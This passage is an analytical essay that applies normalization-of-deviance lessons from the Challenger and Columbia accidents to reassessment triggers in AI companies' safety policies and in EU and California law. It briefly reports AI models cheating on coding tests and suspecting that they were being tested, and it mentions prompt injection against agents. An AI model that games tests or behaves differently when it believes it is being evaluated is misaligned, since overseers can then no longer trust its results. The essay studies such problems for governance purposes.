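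They relied on past success instead. A briefing in October 2002 argued that the shuttle had not suffered dangerous damage from foam in 112 flights. But that count included many flights on which the ramp lost no foam. The ramp was known to have lost foam only six times, and NASA discovered two of those losses after the accident. Even if each loss had a 39 percent chance of destroying the shuttle, the shuttle would still have a 5 percent chance of surviving all six.

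### Cost pressure and practical drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a different process in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organization fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or accidents happen. Managers look for savings and workers for easier methods, so everyday practice moves towards the accident boundary. A shortcut can seem harmless because other safeguards are still working.

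NASA was under this kind of pressure before the Columbia accident. It had promised to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, which meant preparing and flying ten missions in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the schedule appeared to have influenced NASA's decision to fly before it found out why foam was coming off.

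In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook examined how American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Different units had adapted the written procedures to their own work, such as when helicopters routinely entered the area before fighters had checked it for enemy aircraft. Each adaptation made sense for the unit that made it, but other units still expected everyone to follow the original procedures. Snook called this practical drift.

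In Rasmussen's drift, people may cross a line without noticing, and practical drift can happen without anyone's approval. In Vaughan's normalization of deviance, people see the problem in official reviews and accept it. Suppose a product team stops reporting small permission changes while the safety team assumes it still reports them. Automatically comparing the running system with the change register would catch this practical drift. The comparison would not help if a review board read accurate reports and approved every change because it had approved the last one.

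### Hindsight and legitimate learning

Vaughan's explanation differs from the Presidential Commission's. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round becomes a reason to play another. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's reply that "no one was playing" it, because engineering analysis as well as past success had convinced people that it was safe to fly. The record up to 1984 mostly supports her, since NASA had a calculation and a laboratory test to support its decision.

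Her argument is weaker for 1985. According to a summary of her book, she found that NASA broke no rules. But the Presidential Commission found that Marshall did not report the launch constraint to the next level of management, even though NASA's rules required it. That could have been a misunderstanding, but it still departed from the rules.

A more general criticism is that the warning signs look clear only because we know about the accident. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers "had known (or should have known)" about the danger. The book does not settle which was true, and hindsight can distort the judgment that they "should have known." In 2003 NASA's list of critical items included 5,396 hazards. A fair test of Vaughan's theory would also examine anomalies that NASA accepted and that never caused an accident.

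Some of the evidence doesn't depend on hindsight. Ray objected to the joint's design before any shuttle had flown. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed field joint could kill people. Vaughan published her book seven years before the Columbia accident, and the board that investigated it found a very similar history at NASA. However, Columbia was not an independent test of her theory, because the board used her concept in its analysis and she worked with its investigators.

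Normalization of deviance is also hard to distinguish from learning. The first version of a safety standard is often a cautious guess, and engineers may have good reasons to relax it later. If they could never relax it, new measurements could only reassure them or give them an excuse for delay. One way to tell the difference is to ask what result would make the organization reverse its decision. In 1984 Thiokol predicted that erosion would not exceed 0.090 inches. An actual loss of 0.171 inches showed that the calculation did not cover every way a joint could fail.

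Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, said that this should have made NASA suspicious of its analysis of the field joints too. Mulloy replied that the earlier leak test had used too little pressure to reveal a ring that could not seal. This was a plausible explanation for one joint, but the proposed remedy, raising the pressure, could make more holes in the putty. After the change, 88 percent of flights had damaged nozzle joints, up from 56 percent. Accepting erosion in 1984 was therefore defensible as learning, but NASA had much less justification for continuing to accept it after inspecting 51-B.

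### How people get around a numerical limit

NASA had measurements, calculated maximums and a formal rule for stopping launches. The rule worked after 51-B, when a manager used it to impose a launch constraint, but the same manager could waive that constraint. Similarly, an AI developer could release the next update even if its reassessment trigger fired on time.

Staff can also prevent the trigger from firing by reclassifying a change. NASA did this when it classified the foam loss of October 2002 as a task for engineers rather than an anomaly. In the chatbot example, the developer could classify a new training run as a bug fix and leave it out of the count.

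Making a margin look wider is subtler because every number can be genuine. Mulloy told the Commission that NASA had a wide margin, since a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing, more than twice the worst erosion in a field joint, 0.053 inches. Alton Keel, another questioner, pointed out that the flight reviews had compared a predicted 0.090 inches with a tested 0.095, which is a margin of about 5 percent.

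The chatbot's developer could do something similar at the fourth update, when the best estimate of the rise in harmful responses is 12.6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate starts at about 3.6 percent. If the developer switches from the best estimate to the bottom of the interval, the 10 percent trigger no longer fires.

People may also edit the limit or close the record. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Thiokol manager Brian Russell listed 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, the problem was marked closed in NASA's tracking system. Mulloy said this was a mistake, but as a result the constraint did not come up in the final review.

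### What can prevent it

A developer should require a written reason for every "minor" ruling. Each ruling should cite evidence about the current system and state what result would prove it wrong. A previous approval shouldn't count as evidence. The shuttle program produced plenty of documents, but the reason given in the one-page chart on 51-C was partly an earlier approval. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, Naval Reactors, records the rationale for every technical requirement. This makes it easier for a later reviewer to check whether the original reason still applies.

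Independent reviewers can check a sample of the rulings. Suppose a developer has classed 140 changes as minor but should have classed seven of them as major. A random sample of 20 has about a 67 percent chance of including at least one of the seven. Sampling won't find every mistake, but finding one would be a reason to check the rest. Reviewers should read all the rulings on the same component together, because each approval can look reasonable on its own even when the series does not.

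The evidence for independence is suggestive, but it doesn't directly test sampling. After Challenger, NASA created a new safety office at headquarters, but safety staff at its field centers still got most of their money from the programs they oversaw. One official at the Johnson Space Center had to assess his own work. Naval Reactors, by contrast, gives authority over technical requirements to people who don't manage the budget or schedule, and it had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also reports that rockets checked by the independent Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial rockets. The two groups of rockets may have differed in other ways, so we can't credit the whole difference to independent review.

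Reviewers should also compare the latest result with the original standard. In January 1985, Mulloy asked Thiokol to list every earlier case of O-ring erosion. Thiokol responded with its most detailed analysis so far and, for the first time in a flight review, said that cold might make the problem worse. That August, NASA headquarters received a full history of the damage in a briefing that recommended NASA keep flying. The Commission thought the history was detailed enough to require a solution before the next flight. A complete history helps people recognize the problem, but someone also needs the authority to stop the release.

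Another countermeasure is to give every waiver an expiry date. Waivers of the O-ring constraint effectively expired after each flight, but Mulloy issued six of them, which shows how easily renewal can become routine. The deadline for explaining the foam loss was no more effective, because NASA could move it without delaying a launch. A renewal should require new evidence and approval from someone who did not grant the previous waiver. If nobody renews the waiver in time, the restriction should return automatically.

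The Navy's SUBSAFE program, created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, is a useful model. The Navy limited a submarine's depth and maneuvers until independent inspectors had recertified it. SUBSAFE grants few waivers, and program managers can't adapt a requirement without approval from two other organizations. An AI developer could similarly keep an overdue system running with fewer tools or users until it has completed the reassessment. Missing the deadline would then have consequences, but the developer wouldn't have to shut everything down.

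### Normalization of deviance in AI

Security researchers have applied the idea to AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), Johann Rehberger argues that companies have started to trust the output of language models even though it is unreliable and attackers can manipulate it, for example through prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. He worries that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. In his review of 2025, the programmer Simon Willison applied the argument to people who let coding agents run commands without asking for confirmation.

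Trusting an agent because it has run 1,000 commands without an attack is dangerous, since it has not shown that it would resist one. But this misplaced trust is only part of Vaughan's theory. If users never had a rule about confirming commands, they have become overconfident without departing from a standard. If they know the rule and skip it to save time, Rasmussen's account fits better. Vaughan's account would fit if a company recorded successful prompt injections, formally accepted them and used that decision to justify accepting more serious ones.

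The developers' post-mortems discussed earlier provide limited evidence of this pattern. OpenAI's decision to trust users' reactions to GPT-4o over its testers' doubts resembles NASA's preference for reassuring evidence, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that reviewers had knowingly accepted smaller amounts of sycophancy before. Anthropic knowingly accepted a loss of quality when it lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, but it reversed that decision and did not use it to justify a larger loss.

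Zhu found that most of the traced changes to company safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. This finding is closer to Vaughan's theory because it concerns the standards themselves, but it doesn't show whether companies relaxed those commitments after repeatedly breaching them or for some other reason. An outside evaluator who tests a single version can't tell either. The evaluator would need the developer's register, including the reasons for its minor rulings, to see whether reviewers had started citing earlier approvals instead of the safety case and whether the amount of change they accepted had grown.

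## How current AI laws and company policies treat accumulated change

Until February 2026, Anthropic counted accumulated change by comparing each new model with the last one it had fully assessed. It had to do a new assessment after a set amount of progress or a set time. Anthropic has since replaced this rule with regular reports and a vaguer trigger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical triggers and later dropped them. Laws in Europe and California mostly depend on whether a change is "substantial" and leave that judgment to the developer.

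To compare these rules, suppose the developer in the chatbot example releases its twelve updates one month apart. Each update again raises the harmful-response rate by 3 percent, but the chatbot gets no better at tests of dangerous skills. Most of these rules cover only very serious dangers, so suppose too that the harmful responses help people make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a chatbot could become steadily more sycophantic without ever coming near one of its thresholds.

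### Anthropic's earlier trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The version from May 2025 set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic had to give a model a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

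- Automated tests in risky areas showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also call for an assessment at any time.

This trigger had a fixed baseline. Suppose Anthropic fully assessed one model and then built three more, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before. The second would be at 3.2 times the assessed level, and the third, at 5.8 times, would exceed the limit. With a moving baseline, none would need an assessment.

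Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much a model gained from better fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding. This is crude, since six months of intense work count the same as six quiet months. But staff can't avoid a calendar limit by classifying changes as minor.

The policy also let the officer permit less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready, if an assessment put a model just below a capability threshold. The nuclear dose test similarly permits less change as the margin shrinks, but this policy left the reduction to the officer's discretion.

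In the chatbot example, the six-month condition would require assessments at updates 6 and 12. But those assessments might not reveal a gradual loss of refusals, because Anthropic tested models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training. That is a sensible way to measure capability, since it shows what a determined attacker could get from a model. Anthropic did separately assess the safeguards on models that needed stronger ones.

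### Why three months became six

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set the interval at three months, and the company extended it to six months in October 2024. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) discloses that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late. It says the delay allowed better elicitation (getting a model to show its full abilities) and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had also pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

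For the chatbot, the change cuts assessments from four a year to two. Relaxing a deadline just after missing it looks a little like normalization of deviance. However, Anthropic itself reported the lapse, and its reason for the change would have been valid even if it had met the deadline. It could have kept a short automated test every three months and done the full assessment every six.

The same revision removed the sixfold safety buffer that the first policy had called for between tested models and a capability threshold. With that buffer, a model could quadruple its effective compute before its next assessment and still be below the threshold. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the requirement with informal forecasts. That was probably more honest,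 but it left the fourfold limit without a clear justification, because nobody could show that a model would remain safe after another fourfold increase.

### A release below the trigger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about three months after Claude Opus 4. In Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company explained that the new model met neither condition relative to Opus 4, so the policy required no further testing. Anthropic tested it anyway, with a shorter set of evaluations. Some of the results were:

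| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to requests that break the rules | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Coding tasks on which a classifier found cheating | 9% | 12% |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Best speed-up in a code-optimization task | 72.65× | 58.47× |

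The share of harmful responses fell from 2.73 to 1.24 percent, but cheating became slightly more common on some tests. Anthropic also noticed slightly more signs that the model suspected it was being tested, which could make the other results less reliable.

Before releasing Opus 4.1, Anthropic ran no trials with human participants, no expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and no new tests with government partners. It also skipped one of its two internal suites of AI research tasks. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, the blogger thezvi defended the principle of having some threshold for full testing, since nobody wants to run it for a hypothetical version 4.0.1.

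The software problems show that a model can stay "below the trigger" while using up much of the remaining margin. The level of concern was 50 percent, or 21 problems. Opus 4 was 4.4 problems short of it and Opus 4.1 was 2.6 short, so this incremental release used up about 41 percent of the remaining margin. Under a rule like the nuclear one, which allows 10 percent, the result would have needed a closer look. It isn't alarming by itself, because some of the difference may be chance and several AI research scores fell. But one more update of the same size would leave a margin of less than one problem, and it too might count as incremental.

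The addendum also shows how an error in the baseline can mislead. In one test, Anthropic gave the models impossible coding tasks and told them not to cheat. It first reported that Opus 4 cheated 5 percent of the time, then found a mistake and corrected the figure to 19 percent. Opus 4.1 cheated 18 percent of the time, so without the correction, cheating would seem to have more than tripled.

Opus 4.1 did not have a comprehensive assessment, so Opus 4 remained the baseline for the next model. A developer that used its short voluntary tests as a new baseline would lose this protection against small changes adding up unassessed.

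### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, drawing, it said, on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). It removed the fourfold limit and the six-month count. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of any newly released model that is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, a threshold the policy does not quantify.

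Anthropic has already changed the baseline for that comparison. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 2026, Anthropic compared a new model with those in the most recent Risk Report. Since May, it has compared a new model with all models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, in a Risk Report, a system card (the document that accompanies a new model) or elsewhere. Anthropic describes the May revision as refining its approach to these updates.

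Suppose a Risk Report covers model A, and Anthropic then releases B, which is slightly more capable. Anthropic isn't required to analyze the change, but it includes an analysis in B's system card. It then releases C, which is slightly more capable than B. Under the February wording, Anthropic would compare C with A, but under the current wording it can compare C with B. A long series of small improvements could therefore stay below the trigger for a compulsory analysis.

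This is a milder problem than the moving baseline in the chatbot example, because Anthropic has to publish an analysis each time the baseline moves. How much that helps depends on the analysis, and although the policy lists in detail what a Risk Report must contain, it doesn't do the same for these shorter analyses.

The Risk Reports provide a backstop that doesn't depend on comparing models. For every kind of threat, Anthropic has to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. In the chatbot example, the first report would come out between updates 3 and 6. It might not describe the newest version, because since July 2026 a report has only had to cover the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this reasonable change so that teams wouldn't have to rush recent developments into a report, but a developer that releases updates monthly will often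 be one update ahead of its report.

Each report must also discuss "noteworthy" changes in Anthropic's safeguards since the last report. As in aviation, a series of changes could go unreported if each one is too small to be noteworthy.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic must get outside review of a report if the trust requests it, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed important information from the public version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, calls "highly capable" a very high bar. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a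 review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether the company's conclusions were right.

### Comparing a new model with the most capable one

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 shows the current trigger in use. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. It still ran a wide range of evaluations and analysed how the new model affected its latest Risk Report. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly concluded that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

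Comparing each model with the most capable one prevents a company from choosing whichever predecessor is convenient for each release. But it can miss the new risks a less capable model can pose when many more people can use it. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 for general access, which it had not done with Mythos Preview. It therefore analysed two additional dangers that a trigger based only on capability would not have required it to consider: that the model might undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

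Opus 4.8 was also less resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.7 in several settings, until Anthropic applied its safeguards. The system now depends more on its safeguards, as in the earlier example of a filter that offset harmful fine-tuning.

Anthropic did more than its trigger required for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. This is evidence that the company takes small releases seriously, but weaker evidence about the rule, since Anthropic could do much less next time without breaking it.

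### Revising the thresholds

Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after the February rewrite, and two of those revisions changed the threshold for AI that automates research. In February, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the July version, the threshold is met if progress has doubled compared with the rate Anthropic would expect, and with the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant help from AI. Doubling the rate fits two years of gains into one, and because gains multiply, a ninefold yearly gain would become 81-fold.

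Anthropic's comparison used to rely on fixed years, but it now depends on when AI's help became significant. If Anthropic kept judging that this had not happened yet, each faster period could become the standard for the next. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the beginning of dramatic self-improvement and has proved hard to define. It also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged.

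In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers models that could replace scarce world-leading specialists in work on weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The threshold is now stricter in that it covers less severe harm, but looser in that a model must provide more help to meet it.

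Anthropic printed both versions of the threshold side by side in the Opus 4.8 system card and called the change a clarification. It believed its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also hold for the new one. That check is useful, but a reviewer worried about loosening standards would want to know whether new models would cross the old threshold.

Anthropic's policy requires it to "record the differences from the prior draft" whenever it makes a revision, so the baseline for measuring changes to the policy moves with each new version. Anthropic described its April changes as mostly clarifications and its May change to the weapons threshold as another clarification. A reader who follows only the changelog never sees how much the policy has changed in total. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, so anyone can compare versions that are further apart, as Zhu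 did for several companies.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first policy of this kind, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. The company planned to run its evaluations often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

The April 2025 version has no such number. OpenAI explained that reasoning methods now let it improve models with less additional training, and so release them more often. It wanted automated evaluations that could keep up, with "periodic deeper dives" to check them. The reduced need for training is a good reason to abandon a limit based on training compute, because a model can now improve a great deal without reaching it. But it isn't a reason to abandon cumulative limits, since adding up improvements becomes more important if they arrive faster and in smaller steps.

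Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI evaluates every new frontier model that it plans to release. It also re-evaluates an existing model if a change in its deployment means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The framework also covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI has to test an update to find out whether its gain is unexpectedly large, so the rule works best if every update gets at least the automated tests. The framework has no instruction to add up the gains from successive updates. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

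In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described this framework as still the foundation of its approach and added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. The new document requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. These conditions are much like the expiry conditions that Buhl and colleagues proposed. If OpenAI listed "additional training above 10 percent of the original, in total" as a condition, it would have a trigger for accumulated change. But the new document gives no examples, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's conditions are that specific.

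The same document treats the abilities found in one round of testing as a minimum, because better scaffolding may reveal more. This is a sensible response to gains that arrive after release, but it doesn't determine when OpenAI should test again.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its May 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 framework instead calls for a risk assessment when DeepMind first releases a new frontier model, and another for any later version of that model with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. DeepMind reasons that such a change may undermine the earlier justification for accepting the risk. That is the right test, but its result depends on whether staff compare the latest version with the one before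 it or with the one they last assessed, and the rule doesn't specify which.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats some systems as high-risk because of what they do, such as screening job applicants. Once the rules for these systems apply, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

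Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. The definition refers to "a change", in the singular, and doesn't mention adding changes together.

A provider could read the act's test of whether a change affects compliance in two ways. Suppose the chatbot's documentation promises no more than 1,250 harmful responses per 100,000 prompts, and the eighth of twelve updates raises the count from 1,230 to 1,267. On the first reading, that update affects compliance because it takes the count over the limit, even though it is no larger than the other eleven. The provider would catch the accumulated change without adding up the updates, because the limit is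 fixed. On the second reading, the provider would ask whether each 3 percent rise is enough to affect compliance, and could answer no twelve times. The first reading is better because a system either meets the requirement or doesn't, but it works only where the provider has committed to a measurable limit, and many of the act's requirements call for an "appropriate" level of something.

Under the act, if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption is the European counterpart of the FDA's predetermined change control plans, and it carries the same risk of approving a gradual decline in advance.

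Only systems certified by an independent body have a time limit, because their certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. Many providers will assess their own systems and have no certificate to renew. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only after significant design changes, which gives companies a reason to keep modifying old systems in small steps, as aircraft makers did when they kept amending old type certificates.

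The act's drafters took the idea of substantial modification from existing EU product law, which covers goods from toys to industrial machines. A flexible phrase lets the same principle apply to very different products, which no single percentage could do, but it leaves uncertainty about cases like the chatbot's. The act makes the European Commission responsible for guidelines on applying the term. The guidelines would be a good place to tell providers to count all changes since the last conformity assessment, as the Commission already does for railways.

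### General-purpose models in Europe

Different duties apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission explained when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The main indicator is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model twelve times, each time using 3 percent of the original computing power. If the rounds count together, the twelfth brings the total to 36 percent and takes it over the limit. If they count separately, the company could continue indefinitely without reaching the limit. The criterion refers to the compute used for "the modification", which could mean one round or all of them. Adding the rounds together seems closer to its purpose, since otherwise a company could avoid the duties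 by splitting one training run into several.

The Commission set the one-third limit high to avoid making every business that fine-tunes a model a provider, and it acknowledged that few modifications would reach the limit at first. The limit makes sense for deciding who has legal duties, but it is a poor measure of danger because a little fine-tuning can change a model a lot.

When a provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats that training as part of the original model's life cycle, so the provider remains responsible for the model throughout.

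The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, comes closest to a full reassessment trigger. For the most powerful models, a signatory must write a Model Report that justifies its decision to release the model and lists the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined, for example by further training, access to new tools or more computing power during use. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model.

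This rule is based on the state of the justification, so accumulated change counts in principle. But a developer could still miss it by checking only whether the latest update undermined its case. The code therefore also requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

The code also stops developers from using one lightly checked model to justify the next. A developer can do less work on a model if it is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference must normally have been through the full risk assessment itself, although models released before the code also qualify. This is stricter than what the FDA requires when it clears a device because of its similarity to another.

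### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

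The act requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, but doesn't itself define "substantially modified". OpenAI's framework under this law is its Frontier Governance Framework. Each developer must review its framework at least once a year, but the act sets no interval for reassessing a model.

Elsewhere, SB 53 does add up changes. The act covers a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model first trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned three times, with 4 × 10²⁴ operations each time, would pass the threshold in the third round. The legislature could have written a similar sum into the reporting duty.

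Leaving the definition to developers has advantages. They know their systems better than the legislature does, and a number in a statute might be out of date before anyone could amend it. Publication also lets outsiders compare the companies' definitions. A developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer can use a definition with a moving baseline and still comply fully.

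New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state revised it to follow California's law closely, so it likely has the same gap for a developer that splits a large change into small ones.

### The twelve updates under each rule

| Rule | Compared with | Are earlier changes added? | What resets the count | Time limit | First reassessment of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Last comprehensively assessed model | Yes | A comprehensive assessment | Six months | Update 6 |
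| Anthropic, July 2026 | All models with publicly analysed risks | Until the next public analysis | A public analysis of the risks | Three to six months | Between updates 3 and 6 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Existing reports on the model | Not specified | New reports | No fixed interval | Possibly never |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None | Possibly never |
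| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The act's requirements and the planned changes | Not specified | A new conformity assessment | Four or five years, if certified | When the provider finds that compliance is affected |
| EU one-third test | Original model's training compute | Not specified | Not specified | None | Update 12 at 3% of compute each, if added; otherwise never |
| EU code of practice | Justification in the Model Report | In principle | An updated Model Report | Six months for the most capable models | Update 6 at the latest |
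| California's SB 53 | Existing model | The developer decides | The developer decides | None for models | Depends on the developer's definition |

The one-third test determines who has a provider's duties, so passing it would not directly cause a reassessment. In every row, the developer or the company modifying the model is the first to decide whether it has reached the limit. Regulators in Europe and California can challenge that decision, but only if they know about the small changes.

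Every definite date the table gives for reassessing the chatbot comes from a calendar-based rule. None of these rules limits how much a safety measure, such as the harmful-response rate, can worsen in total. A calendar limit works reasonably well when updates are monthly. If the developer released all twelve updates in twelve weeks, the rate would rise by 43 percent before a six-month limit was half over. Releases seem to be speeding up. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that the model arrived only six weeks after its predecessor and that incremental updates are coming more rapidly.

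### Flexible judgements and fixed triggers

Companies make a serious argument that the science of testing AI is too immature for precise rules. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that fixed lists of safeguards were too rigid for future models. It now asks for a strong argument that a system is safe and lets the developer choose how to argue this. A rule that tied developers to the tests of 2023 would be useless by now.

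This argument supports flexibility about how to judge a system's safety much more strongly than flexibility about when to judge it. Anthropic separated the two in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and began asking for a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also kept the fourfold limit and set the six-month one, both counted from the last comprehensive assessment. These changes let the content of the assessment change with the science while keeping the trigger simple enough for an outsider to check.

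A fourfold increase in effective compute may have been the wrong threshold, and effective compute may now be the wrong unit, since so much improvement comes after the original training. But a developer can change the unit and still measure from a fixed baseline. Under California's law, it could do so in the framework it already has to publish, by defining a model as substantially modified once the total change since its last full assessment passes a stated limit. The developer would then be legally required to follow that limit.
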